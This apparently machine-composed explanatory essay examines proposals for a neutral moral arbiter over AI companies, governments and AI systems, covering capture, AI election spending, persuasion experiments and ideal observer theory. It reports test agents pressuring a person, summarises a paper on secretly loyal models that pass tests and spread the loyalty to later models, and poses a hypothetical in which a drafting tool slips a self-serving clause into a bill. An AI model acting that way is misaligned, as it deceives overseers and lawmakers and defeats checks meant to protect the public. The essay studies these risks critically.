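# Proposals for a neutral moral authority to check AI systems, companies and governments

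## What is meant by a higher moral authority over AI and institutions?

Proposals for a neutral moral authority over artificial intelligence (AI) call for an arbiter, meaning a person, body or system that judges the conduct of others and whose judgments they heed. The arbiter would have no stake in the outcome. It would restrain both AI systems that behave badly and people who use money, information or AI itself to manipulate companies, governments and legislatures for their own ends. No such arbiter exists. The proposals draw on older roles (judge, regulator, auditor, religious leader) but differ on nearly everything else, including whether the arbiter should be human.

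In 2026 people inside the AI industry joined the call. On 25 May Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spoke at the presentation in the Vatican. He conceded that every frontier developer (a company building the most capable models of its time) works under commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures that can conflict with doing right, and he asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" (Olah 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone* (Wagman 2026) sets his remarks beside one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk". These admissions are decent evidence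 that the problem is real, but they commit Anthropic to little, because Olah asked for critics and not for anyone able to overrule the company.

### The argument, step by step

Advocates seldom set out the whole argument. In full it runs something like this:

1. Companies judge the safety and conduct of their own AI systems, and they profit from a favourable verdict.
2. Governments, which ought to check the companies, depend on them for the technology and for knowledge of it, and have their own uses for AI.
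3. Interested people, and perhaps AI systems, can manipulate both companies and governments. Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or bypassing someone's judgment instead of giving reasons.
4. Existing institutions (courts, legislatures, regulators, the press) cannot correct these failures, even after reform. *This step needs the most proof.*
5. An arbiter outside companies and governments, and above both, could correct them.
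6. So people should create such an arbiter, or recognise one that already has the standing.

The claim about companies has good support. Two McGill University professors, writing in Stuff (2026), describe "ethics owners", staff who must respond to outside criticism of a company while working entirely inside it. Many of the developers in their research question the morality of their own work but set those questions aside under pressure to move fast. Companies also abandon written promises. Julie Owono, a lawyer and founding member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, gives an example in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and its chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made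 sense with competitors racing ahead.

Governments depend on companies most visibly in computer security. Another article in Just Security discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model with consequences for the world's digital infrastructure. Although no law required it, Anthropic tried to give the operators of critical infrastructure a head start on attackers through a programme named Project Glasswing, but unauthorised users reportedly gained access to the model. Governments are not impartial either. Owono notes that the US military had used Anthropic's model in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and that the Department of Defense labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which some commentators saw as political retaliation.

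The remaining claim is that existing institutions cannot do the job. Its most pessimistic defenders argue that officials have too much to keep track of. People who use AI for fraud, predatory selling or political influence get better at it as their tools improve, and their rivals must copy them or lose. A regulator who wants to protect the public therefore faces many complicated, changing schemes at once. The industry's lobbyists understand the technology better than she does, have more money, and can use the technology to influence her opinions. Some of them take government posts and write the policy. On this view, an official is honest only by chance, and those who are honest are badly overloaded. They conclude that only new institutions, designed to resist corruption and people without conscience, would have any hope of succeeding.

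Each of those mechanisms is plausible, but "cannot" is too strong. Defenders of this view appeal to nearly all historical precedent, but they do not examine a regulator that failed or explain the ones that succeeded. Their argument also counts against the new authority they propose. If well-funded people with AI can outwit or infiltrate every existing agency, they can presumably do the same to a new one, which would begin with fewer staff, no settled case law and no public habit of obeying it.

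*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) offers a narrower defence. It describes the rule of law, universities and a free press as the backbone of democratic life, and attributes the strength of such institutions to their ability to adapt while people continue to accept them as legitimate. That ability depends on relationships between people. If AI erodes those relationships, institutions will weaken just as their work grows. But damage to a court or a newspaper is as much a reason to repair it as to seek a higher authority.

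Several writers accept that companies cannot police themselves but think ordinary government still has options. The McGill professors in Stuff want an independent regulator with the power to refuse approval, like the agencies that can reject a drug or block a reactor, and they want the public to set the moral standards it enforces. They concede that AI moves faster than a drug trial, crosses borders and is not a single product that can be approved. They argue that a regulator could instead rule on particular decisions, such as whether a company may release a powerful model or a police force may deploy one. The Mythos article in Just Security also calls on democratic governments to regulate, and points to the binding duties that the European Union's AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models.

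Some deny that there is much of a gap. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, a submission to the US telecoms agency, argues that companies already answer to customers, business partners and investors, as well as to general law, and that any further intervention needs a good justification. This argument works best where the customer bears the harm. It is weaker where other people do, since a firm that buys an AI system to mislead voters or officials may be satisfied with it.

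The evidence so far shows that existing institutions have not done the job, but not that they would still fail if reformed. Governments can increase thin budgets, pass missing laws and stop relying on companies' goodwill. An advocate of a higher authority therefore has to show that even a regulator with the powers of a drug agency would fail, and that the new arbiter would not fail for the same reasons.

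### Power, authority and independence

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "authority" to mean several different things. One of them is power, which needs nobody's approval. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, defines power over someone as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs and desires when they cannot do the same in return. A lender that can remotely disable your car after a missed payment has power over you. Lazar measures such power by its degree (how much it can do to you), its scope (how much of your life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one agent holds it over). An arbiter able to enforce rulings on every AI company and government would score high on all three, even though people describe it as a remedy for concentrated power.

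Moral authority is standing that leads others to heed a judgment because they think its source is fair or right, apart from any force behind it. Similarly, a doctor can tell a patient to stop smoking but cannot make them stop, and a patient who does stop does so out of trust. Philosophers would call the doctor a *theoretical* authority, whose judgment is a reason to believe something, as opposed to a *practical* authority, whose directive is a reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) draws this distinction. Moral authority is also easy to claim. Tech Policy Press' *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play* complains that technology executives and investors have swapped utopian promises for moral pronouncements about AI, so that the people who need to be judged are now trying to act as judges.

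Legitimate authority is the right to make decisions for others that they have good reason to accept, even when they disagree. For example, the losing side in a civil case may believe the judge's ruling is wrong and still have reason to pay because of who issued it and how. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason because it doesn't depend on the ruling's merits. A ruler can be obeyed without having the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* uses the usual term, de facto authority, for cases where someone claims that right and enough people acquiesce, whether or not the claim is true. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for legitimate authority, roughly that people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by deciding for themselves.

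Good judgment alone does not give anyone the right to decide. Lazar's example is the smartphone software for tracing contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Google and Apple chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into the manual tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar argues that, even if the companies weighed privacy against public health correctly, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries. He therefore asks what power is used for, how it is used and who holds it, and a good answer to the first question does not make up for a bad answer to either of the others. Any moral arbiter, however wise, would also need to follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise its power.

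Impartiality means giving no one's interests extra weight because of who they are. A referee who awards the same penalty against either team is impartial. Independence means freedom from control by those being judged, whether through appointment, pay, information, tenure or removal. A driving examiner is independent of a driving school if the school does not hire her, pay her or arrange her dismissal. A person can have either quality without the other, though people often treat them as one. An examiner on the school's payroll might mark every candidate fairly, while one with no tie to the school might be biased against young drivers.

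Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, with or without bribery. For example, an auditor may want next year's contract, have lunch with the finance director, and slowly learn which questions cause unpleasantness. After some years he is effectively working for the company, even if he has never taken a bribe or told a lie.

### Three different jobs

People who ask for a moral authority over AI usually want it to do three separate jobs: say what is right, find out what happened, and make someone stop. A body that does one of these well often cannot do the others.

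Pope Leo can say what is right and a very large audience will listen, but he cannot inspect a company's servers or halt the release of a model. Three days after the encyclical appeared, the Catholic Herald (2026) worried that moral appeals may not stop the people driving AI forward from doing whatever they are able to do. Ordinary citizens can also be left giving advice they have no power to enforce. Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a version of Claude but kept the final decision. The McGill professors call it "participation-washing" when an organisation presents such advice as if it were public power.

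Finding out what happened takes access and technical skill more than moral standing. An air-accident investigator may establish exactly why an aircraft crashed but have no power to ground the fleet. Access can also be limited in practice. The Canadian government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems, but the departments report on themselves, so readers see what the department chose to write down.

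An institution can have the power to stop someone while having very little else that makes a moral authority. Officials in Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information, cyberbullying and the disclosure of personal data. The suspension took effect, although Owono, in Just Security, doubts that such sweeping bans satisfy the human-rights test of legality, necessity and proportionality.

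One body can also hold different powers over different matters. Meta's Oversight Board issues binding decisions on individual posts but can only make recommendations on general policy. When Meta took down an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities, the Board overturned the removal and Meta reversed its decision. That case doesn't show that the Board can restrain Meta's wider conduct.

### Five questions for any proposal

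Since the word "independent" appears in nearly every proposal, it tells a reader very little. Five plainer questions do more work:

1. Who appoints it? Whoever picks the members can pick friends, or people who already agree.
2. Who pays it? A funder need not give orders if everyone knows that the money comes up for renewal.
3. What can it see? An arbiter that depends on documents its subjects choose to hand over will mostly learn what suits them.
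4. What can it compel? The answer may be a halt to a release, a fine, access to records, or only a public reply.
5. Who can remove it? If the people under judgment can dismiss the arbiter, they control it. If nobody can, a bad arbiter stays. Lazar counts review, and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct, among the conditions for using power legitimately.

The answers help show whether an arbiter is independent and able to investigate and stop someone. They do not establish that its moral judgments are correct, because a well-chosen, well-funded body with full access can still be wrong about ethics.

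Owono calls for a "third way", independent of states and companies and answerable only to the public interest. She wants oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users to act together as counterweights, rather than a single supreme judge. She recommends open nominations from a worldwide pool, with each oversight body choosing its own members. (Meta chose her and many of the other first members of the Oversight Board, which now does its own recruiting.) To pay for oversight, she suggests an industry-wide fund, similar to the Universal Service Funds that helped extend internet access, so that no single company controls the money. She also wants decisions to be binding, and overseers to publish whether companies carry them out, in a form that investors and advertisers can use.

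Her answers to other questions are weaker. She wants overseers with the mandate and resources to anticipate harm before it spreads, but she does not say which records or systems they could demand to inspect, or who could remove them. Self-selection keeps the company out of appointments but also gives outsiders no say in them, and "the public interest" does not identify anyone who could dismiss a board member. Binding power is also hard to secure. Meta agreed to accept the Board's rulings, but a company that does not agree would have to be forced, normally by a state, which is one of the two parties the third way was supposed to be independent of.

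Other proposals involve very different arbiters. Some companies create their own overseers, such as boards, trusts and safety committees. Others hire outside auditors. In a newer version of this approach, governments would license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check whether AI developers meet set safety outcomes. The industry could also fund a self-regulatory organisation to write and enforce rules for its members under government supervision. Public regulators would get their powers from legislation, and international panels would get theirs from agreements between states. Religious leaders offer moral judgment but cannot command anyone, while citizens' assemblies consist of members of the population chosen by lot, a method called sortition. The most radical proposal is to make an AI system the arbiter.

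## How do companies, officials and AI systems manipulate the bodies meant to check them?

Most ways of manipulating an overseer are older than AI. Donors can help elect friendly legislators, regulators may go easy on a company they hope to work for, and a company that holds all the technical records can choose what an inspector learns. AI adds a low-cost way to persuade large numbers of people and, possibly, systems that seek influence for themselves. Election filings document the spending quite well, and researchers have measured AI persuasion in very large experiments, but hardly anyone has measured how any of this affects officials' decisions.

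### Where persuasion stops

An overseer who never heard from the companies she oversees would write bad rules, so influence as such can't be the problem. What separates persuasion from manipulation is whether people get reasons that they can examine and reject. Lazar's account of power takes in both. In his example, Alice wants Bob to reveal his firm's secrets. She can threaten to have his arm broken, or she can show him evidence that society would benefit if the secrets came out. Either way she exercises power over Bob, but if her evidence is honest, only the threat takes the decision away from him. (Many philosophers would call the threat coercion and keep "manipulation" for subtler methods. The public loses its overseer's judgment in both cases.)

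Open lobbying is usually persuasion rather than manipulation. A lobbyist who names her client and presents figures that a committee's staff can check is offering reasons, even if they are self-interested. The access tends to be unfair, because her client can afford forty meetings and a patients' group only one.

Whether selective evidence deceives depends largely on what the listener knows. Suppose a company runs seven safety tests and publishes only the six that went well. Officials who know they are hearing one side, and who can order their own tests, can treat the company like a barrister in court. But if nobody else has run any tests and the company presents the six as the whole record, it deceives the officials even if every sentence it writes is true.

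A company's threat to relocate is harder to classify. The company may be unable to afford the new rule, in which case the legislature needs to know. It may be bluffing, which is deception. Or it may be able to afford the rule but intend to leave anyway as a warning to other legislatures, which is pressure even though what it says is true. An official would need the company's accounts and plans to tell these cases apart, and the company holds those records.

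Industry-funded election adverts are also a difficult case. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI-funded political committees, planned to campaign on issues like the economy and immigration even if that meant never mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Committees on both sides of the dispute over AI regulation have names that don't mention AI, such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC. One advert repeated President Trump's praise for a Utah congresswoman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Such adverts can be entirely true, but a voter would probably want to know that AI money paid for them and is unlikely to look up the filings.

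### Campaign money

Political spending influences a legislature by helping friendly candidates win and by frightening the others. The model for AI companies was Fairshake, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US federal elections) that the cryptocurrency industry funded in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and giving generously to allies in both parties. Spending records don't show when a legislator changes her vote because she fears being the next target.

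Two networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 US midterm elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's count of $79 million spent across 68 House and Senate seats. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives the same total and adds that most of it was spent before November. Reports differ on how much each side spent. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays CNBC's analysis of filings up to 20 October, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher figures from after the vote.

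| | For lighter regulation (Leading the Future) | For stricter regulation (mainly Public First) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards and more room for state laws |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending to 20 October (UA.News) | About $34 million | About $39 million |
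| Spending over the whole campaign (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by Public First's own count |
| Backed candidates who won (NDTV Profit) | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

The later figures total at least $117 million, well above $79 million. The lower count covers spending on particular federal seats, which may explain some of the gap. Neither total includes Meta's plans for state contests, where the company had set aside $65 million for two committees of its own, according to the Los Angeles Times.

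Frontier developers and their investors paid for much of the campaign on both sides. Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic would have to obey the stricter rules that the group wants, but so would its competitors. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred a nonprofit associated with Public First from spending Anthropic's donations on elections, but money that covers a group's other costs can free the rest for campaigning.

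Neither side has been fully open about its money. Public First's network received millions from donors whose names are not public, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, says Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog's allegation that this broke disclosure rules remains unproven.

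The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending may have only replaced one supporter of regulation with another.

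In the general election, Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats, which makes its 41 wins much less impressive. In a riskier race, two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts crypto and AI committees together and finds that they lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known result. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

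Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan group, told Scripps News that it was "absolutely working" and would bring results once the new Congress took office. Both could be right, since a political committee can back losing candidates and still make the winners cautious. Votes in the next Congress will be better evidence than the election results, though they won't reveal the bills that nobody dared to introduce.

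### Jobs, information and dependence

An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody mentions the job. People also move from companies into government, where they may write rules they recently lobbied against. Economists count both among the routes to regulatory capture. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired a former US Army Secretary two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. The short gap doesn't establish that he did the company any favours in office. And an agency that refused to hire anyone from industry would understand the technology even less than it does now.

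A company can manipulate an oversight body by controlling information, even without a friendly official. The company has the training records, test results and incident logs, and an inspector can only ask about problems she already suspects. It can withhold a document as a trade secret, or release ten thousand pages the night before a hearing. It can also define the measure others use to judge it. Paying for an outside audit doesn't necessarily help if the company picks the auditor and decides what he can examine.

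Dependence on a supplier can also weaken oversight. A ministry that runs its work on one company's models will hesitate to fine that company, even if the company makes no threats. Legislatures are moving toward the same dependence. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, reports that a fifth of state-level legislative staff in the United States already used AI and that another two-fifths were considering it. Schneier and Sanders would rather have a legislator draft bills with a trustworthy AI tool under his exclusive control than with a corporate lobbyist. I think most people would agree, but few legislators have a tool that only they control. If staff draft with a commercial model, its maker can influence which arguments come up first without anyone in the legislature noticing.

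Dependence can also give officials power over companies. If the "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic was retaliation, officials used it to pressure a company they were supposed to judge on its merits.

### Persuasion in bulk

Legislators and regulators learn what the public wants partly from letters, which are easy to fake. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator invited comments on changes to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. An organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported net neutrality used a script to generate 7 million more. The fakes were easy to spot because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique.

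Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University recall this episode in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They tested whether a language model could write letters that were harder to spot. In 2020 they had student assistants write left- and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They then trained GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on those letters and had it produce new ones. A program sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. The researchers counted replies, assuming that a busy office would ignore an obviously robotic message.

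Overall response rates differed by only 2%. The researchers found no reliable difference on gun control, health and education, but on the other three issues legislators answered the machine's letters at rates about 4% lower. Some legislators did catch mistakes, including one in a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father.

This is now dated, and current models would make fewer such slips. No well-known study has repeated the experiment on legislators with a recent model. The Social Science Research Council describes a follow-up that would instead survey Americans to learn whether they lose interest in writing to politicians once they know that AI might be writing too. A reply only indicates that somebody believed the letter was real. Kreps and Kriner recommend that legislators give less weight to the volume of mail and rely more on district polls and town meetings.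 That sounds sensible and needs no new institution, but it also means that honest letters will count for less.

Politicians also use AI to influence voters, who are the final check on them. International Business Times UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 adverts made at least partly with AI, at a cost of $137 million. Only 27% carried a notice saying so. Republicans and their allies sponsored 81% of them and Democrats 12%. In one, the Republican senators' campaign committee showed an artificial version of a Democratic candidate in Texas voicing comments he never made, which deceived anyone who took it for real footage. Many of the other adverts may have used AI only to save on filming.

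The best measurements of AI persuasion come from experiments in which people talk with a model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models that was trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and the researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9.

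Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than a point. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked better, but accuracy suffered. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to make things up persuaded no better. The researchers also trained a small, freely available model to be as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so the richest companies aren't the only ones that can build such systems.

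*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later preprint first released in June 2026, compared AI with 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Forty-three of them returned for coaching with the system that had beaten them, and were still 4.1 points behind afterwards.

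The AI's advantage over human debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. In another test, the AI and professional canvassers each tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

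This technique is hard to classify as either legitimate persuasion or manipulation. Each claim offers a reason, as legitimate persuasion should. But the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 15 minutes, which left participants little chance to weigh each one. They were almost no more likely to suspect lies when more of the claims were false.

### Does it last, and does it move votes?

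Most of the effect fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in the opinion experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same statements again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up on the donors, after about four and a half months, found no detectable effect on a new donation from either the AI or the canvassers. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, but after only one month.

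A change of opinion also doesn't reliably lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tried to get people to sign real petitions. In the second, a conversation with AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, a large effect. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

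All of these participants were taking paid surveys, and it is doubtful whether many people would argue with a chatbot about politics for a quarter of an hour in their own time. None of the experiments measured votes or tested legislators or regulators, who hear from the other side and have staff to check what they are told.

I still wouldn't dismiss the results on these grounds. Lazar points out that a tiny influence on each person can decide an election in an evenly divided country, and 1.9 points is a fair amount to remain ten months after one chat. People who use the same assistant every day might have many such chats. The experiments make large-scale influence plausible for anyone who can hold people's attention, though holding attention is harder than writing the arguments.

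### When the AI is the one doing it

In those experiments a person told the model what to argue, so the model was a tool and the person was responsible. Lazar suggests that a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. He thinks chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. That is debatable, because their makers decide so much of what they will say.

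In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents under test had put pressure on a real person. A legislature would be a much bigger target, and no AI system is publicly known to have steered one on its own initiative. The closest examples are fairly mild. Schneier and Sanders mention a law passed in Brazil in 2023 that AI had written in full, but the AI wrote it on request and didn't decide that there should be such a law. A system that steered a legislature well might leave few traces, so the lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring.

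Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that if AI systems take over these people's work, a would-be dictator will no longer need their cooperation, only AI systems that are loyal to him.

That loyalty could be hidden. A company's chief executive, or a few engineers with enough access, might train a model to serve customers normally while secretly favouring one person's interests. The model could behave perfectly in tests and act on its hidden loyalty only when the stakes were high. If the company then used it to help build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and governments and armies that bought those models would bring it into their own systems. An overseer who used one of these models to inspect the company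 would be relying on a compromised model.

The paper describes what could happen and does not claim that anyone has done it. It assumes that AI will become capable enough to replace most of the people whose refusal now matters, and that the plotters could hide their work from colleagues and rival developers. It proposes rules against AI assistance with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems so that no small group has them to itself. Outsiders would find the audits difficult. A model with a secret loyalty may pass every test of its behaviour, so the auditor would also need the company's own records of how it trained the model.

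## Could any judge be neutral enough to deserve obedience?

Suppose nobody has bribed, deceived, frightened or otherwise manipulated an overseer, and she doesn't depend on any company for information. She still has to decide which conduct is wrong, and other people still have to decide whether to obey her. Philosophers have mostly treated these as separate problems. Good judgment might make her worth listening to without giving anyone a reason to obey her.

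### The impartial spectator

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, argues that we approve of someone's conduct when we imagine ourselves in their situation and find that we share the feelings behind it. We judge ourselves in a similar way, using other people's reactions as a mirror. But real onlookers may not know the facts, or may have something to gain. Smith thought most people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, so they learn to imagine a better onlooker, who knows what happened and has no tie to anyone involved. He wrote that to compare our own interests with someone else's, we have to look "with the eyes of a third person".

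Smith's spectator is a person's own conscience, not a public official. A man whom public opinion condemns can appeal to this "much higher tribunal", as Smith calls it, by dividing himself in two and letting one half examine the other. This may help an honest executive who wonders whether her company is behaving badly, but it does little to restrain a dishonest one, who can imagine a spectator that agrees with him.

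An imagined spectator can also share the prejudices of the society around it. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, therefore reads Smith as describing two stages. People first learn to be fair by the standards of their own society, which a slaveholder might do by treating other slaveholders evenly. They may later extend the same fairness to everyone their actions affect. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans, knew that the usual excuses for the trade were false, and could picture what his captives felt. Ben-Moshe admits that Newton's conversion to Christianity may explain part of the change.

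A judge can be impartial among the people she considers and still overlook most of the people her decisions affect. For example, a regulator who treats every resident of her state equally may give no thought to people abroad who use the same AI model.

### Firth's ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, turned the spectator into a definition. Roughly, to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, lists the traits Firth gave this observer. Each removes a familiar cause of bad judgment:

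- Omniscient. The observer knows every non-moral fact, which excludes mistakes made through ignorance. Firth leaves out moral facts, since a definition of "right" would be circular if the observer had to know already what was right.
- Omnipercipient. The observer can vividly imagine everything it knows, including how each person's life feels from the inside. A judge who reads that 400 people lost their savings, and feels nothing much, fails this condition.
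- Disinterested. It gives no extra weight to itself, its friends or its country.
- Dispassionate. It feels no jealousy, gratitude or love towards particular people that could sway it. Some philosophers object here, because they think that a parent, for example, ought to favour her own child.
- Consistent. It reacts the same way to the same case, so that the order of the hearings or the judge's mood makes no difference.
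- Normal in other respects. Apart from these traits the observer is human, which excludes a mind so alien that its approval would mean nothing to us.

Firth remarked that any plausible description of an ideal observer would partly describe God. No person comes close to fitting that description, and whether a machine could is a separate question. Firth's theory explains what makes a moral judgment true. It doesn't propose that anyone serve as the observer, or prescribe how people should reach their judgments.

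Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, argues that we could predict an ideal observer's verdicts even if nobody can occupy its position, much as we can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation. One way is to watch people of outstanding character, such as Dorothy Day, who opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. She treated poverty as urgent and took no account of the motion of comets, so an ideal observer probably would too.

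This is convincing for destitution or torture, but less helpful for a question like who should pay when an AI model causes harm, because admirable people disagree about it. Ben-Moshe concedes that a complicated political decision might need more information than any human could handle, but those are the decisions people want an arbiter for.

### What if two ideal observers disagree?

Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, objected that two observers might meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently. An observer can know what will happen and imagine how it will feel, but this may not determine how much the observer minds. Brandt, who had studied the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona, reported that they minded rough treatment of animals less than most white Americans did, although they did not think animals felt less pain. If he was right, more information would not have resolved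 the disagreement between the two groups.

The objection is serious because Firth's definition refers to *any* ideal observer. If one approves of an act and another disapproves, the act is neither right nor wrong. If ideal observers disagreed, whoever appointed one of them as arbiter would also be choosing the verdict.

Taliaferro surveys the replies in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* (2005). In 1988 he had argued that there is no reason to suppose ideal observers would disagree. This is hard to test, because real people who disagree are always ignorant or biased to some degree. Thomas Carson had accepted in 1984 that ideal observers might disagree, and concluded that some moral questions have an objectively correct answer and others do not. Ben-Moshe defends a similar position, in which a few limits bind every society (no slavery, no genocide) and local customs can vary within them.

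Another solution is to give the observer more traits, until all observers have to agree. Firth considered adding love and compassion but decided against it, because he did not think they necessarily make someone a better judge, even if they make her a better person. Campbell adds benevolence, which he defines as impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures. The result is a form of utilitarianism, the doctrine that welfare is what ultimately matters. He also accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

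Many people would welcome an arbiter described as informed, rational, impartial and benevolent, but few would expect that description to commit them to the Repugnant Conclusion. Carson's reply is safer, although it means the arbiter could give no verdict on questions where ideal observers would disagree.

### Three ways to be neutral

People who ask for a neutral judge may want any of three things. They may want a judge with no stake in the dispute, who will be equally well off whoever wins. They may want one who has not already made up her mind about it. Or they may want one who relies on no contested moral doctrine, so that everyone affected could accept the principles behind her ruling, whatever their religion or philosophy.

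Courts have decent tools for dealing with a judge's financial interests and political involvement. A judge can sell her shares, and a party can ask her to step down from a case if she campaigned for the law under challenge. Courts have no similar tool for moral doctrine. A bishop with no investments and no opinion on a particular bill still has a theology, and a secular economist still has a view about what counts as a cost.

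In a hypothetical case, a state legislature is considering a bill that would require outside safety tests for new AI models and let people sue a developer whose model injures them. One developer runs three data centres in the state, which employ 900 people and pay for much of a county's school budget. It privately tells legislative leaders that it will move all three unless they remove the right to sue.

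A committee aide asks an AI drafting tool, which runs on the company's own model, for an amendment that addresses the company's concerns. The amendment deletes the right to sue. It also lets developers choose who tests their models, which nobody had requested. The aide does not notice the addition. The committee adopts the amendment late on a Friday, and the legislature passes the amended bill.

A campaign group challenges the amendment, and three judges consider it separately. None of them owns shares in the company, lives near the data centres or has ever commented on the bill.

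One judge counts welfare. State economists tell her that losing the data centres would cost residents $300 million over ten years. She thinks there is an even chance the threat is a bluff, so she puts the expected loss at $150 million. The original bill would have prevented about $100 million of harm to residents over the same period. The amendment therefore leaves them $50 million better off, and she upholds it.

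Her ruling depends on counting only residents. If the data centres moved, another state would gain most of the jobs and taxes that this one lost, and safer models would also protect people elsewhere. A judge who also counted people outside the state could use the same estimates and strike the amendment down. She might also decide that giving in would invite more threats, and count the harm from those.

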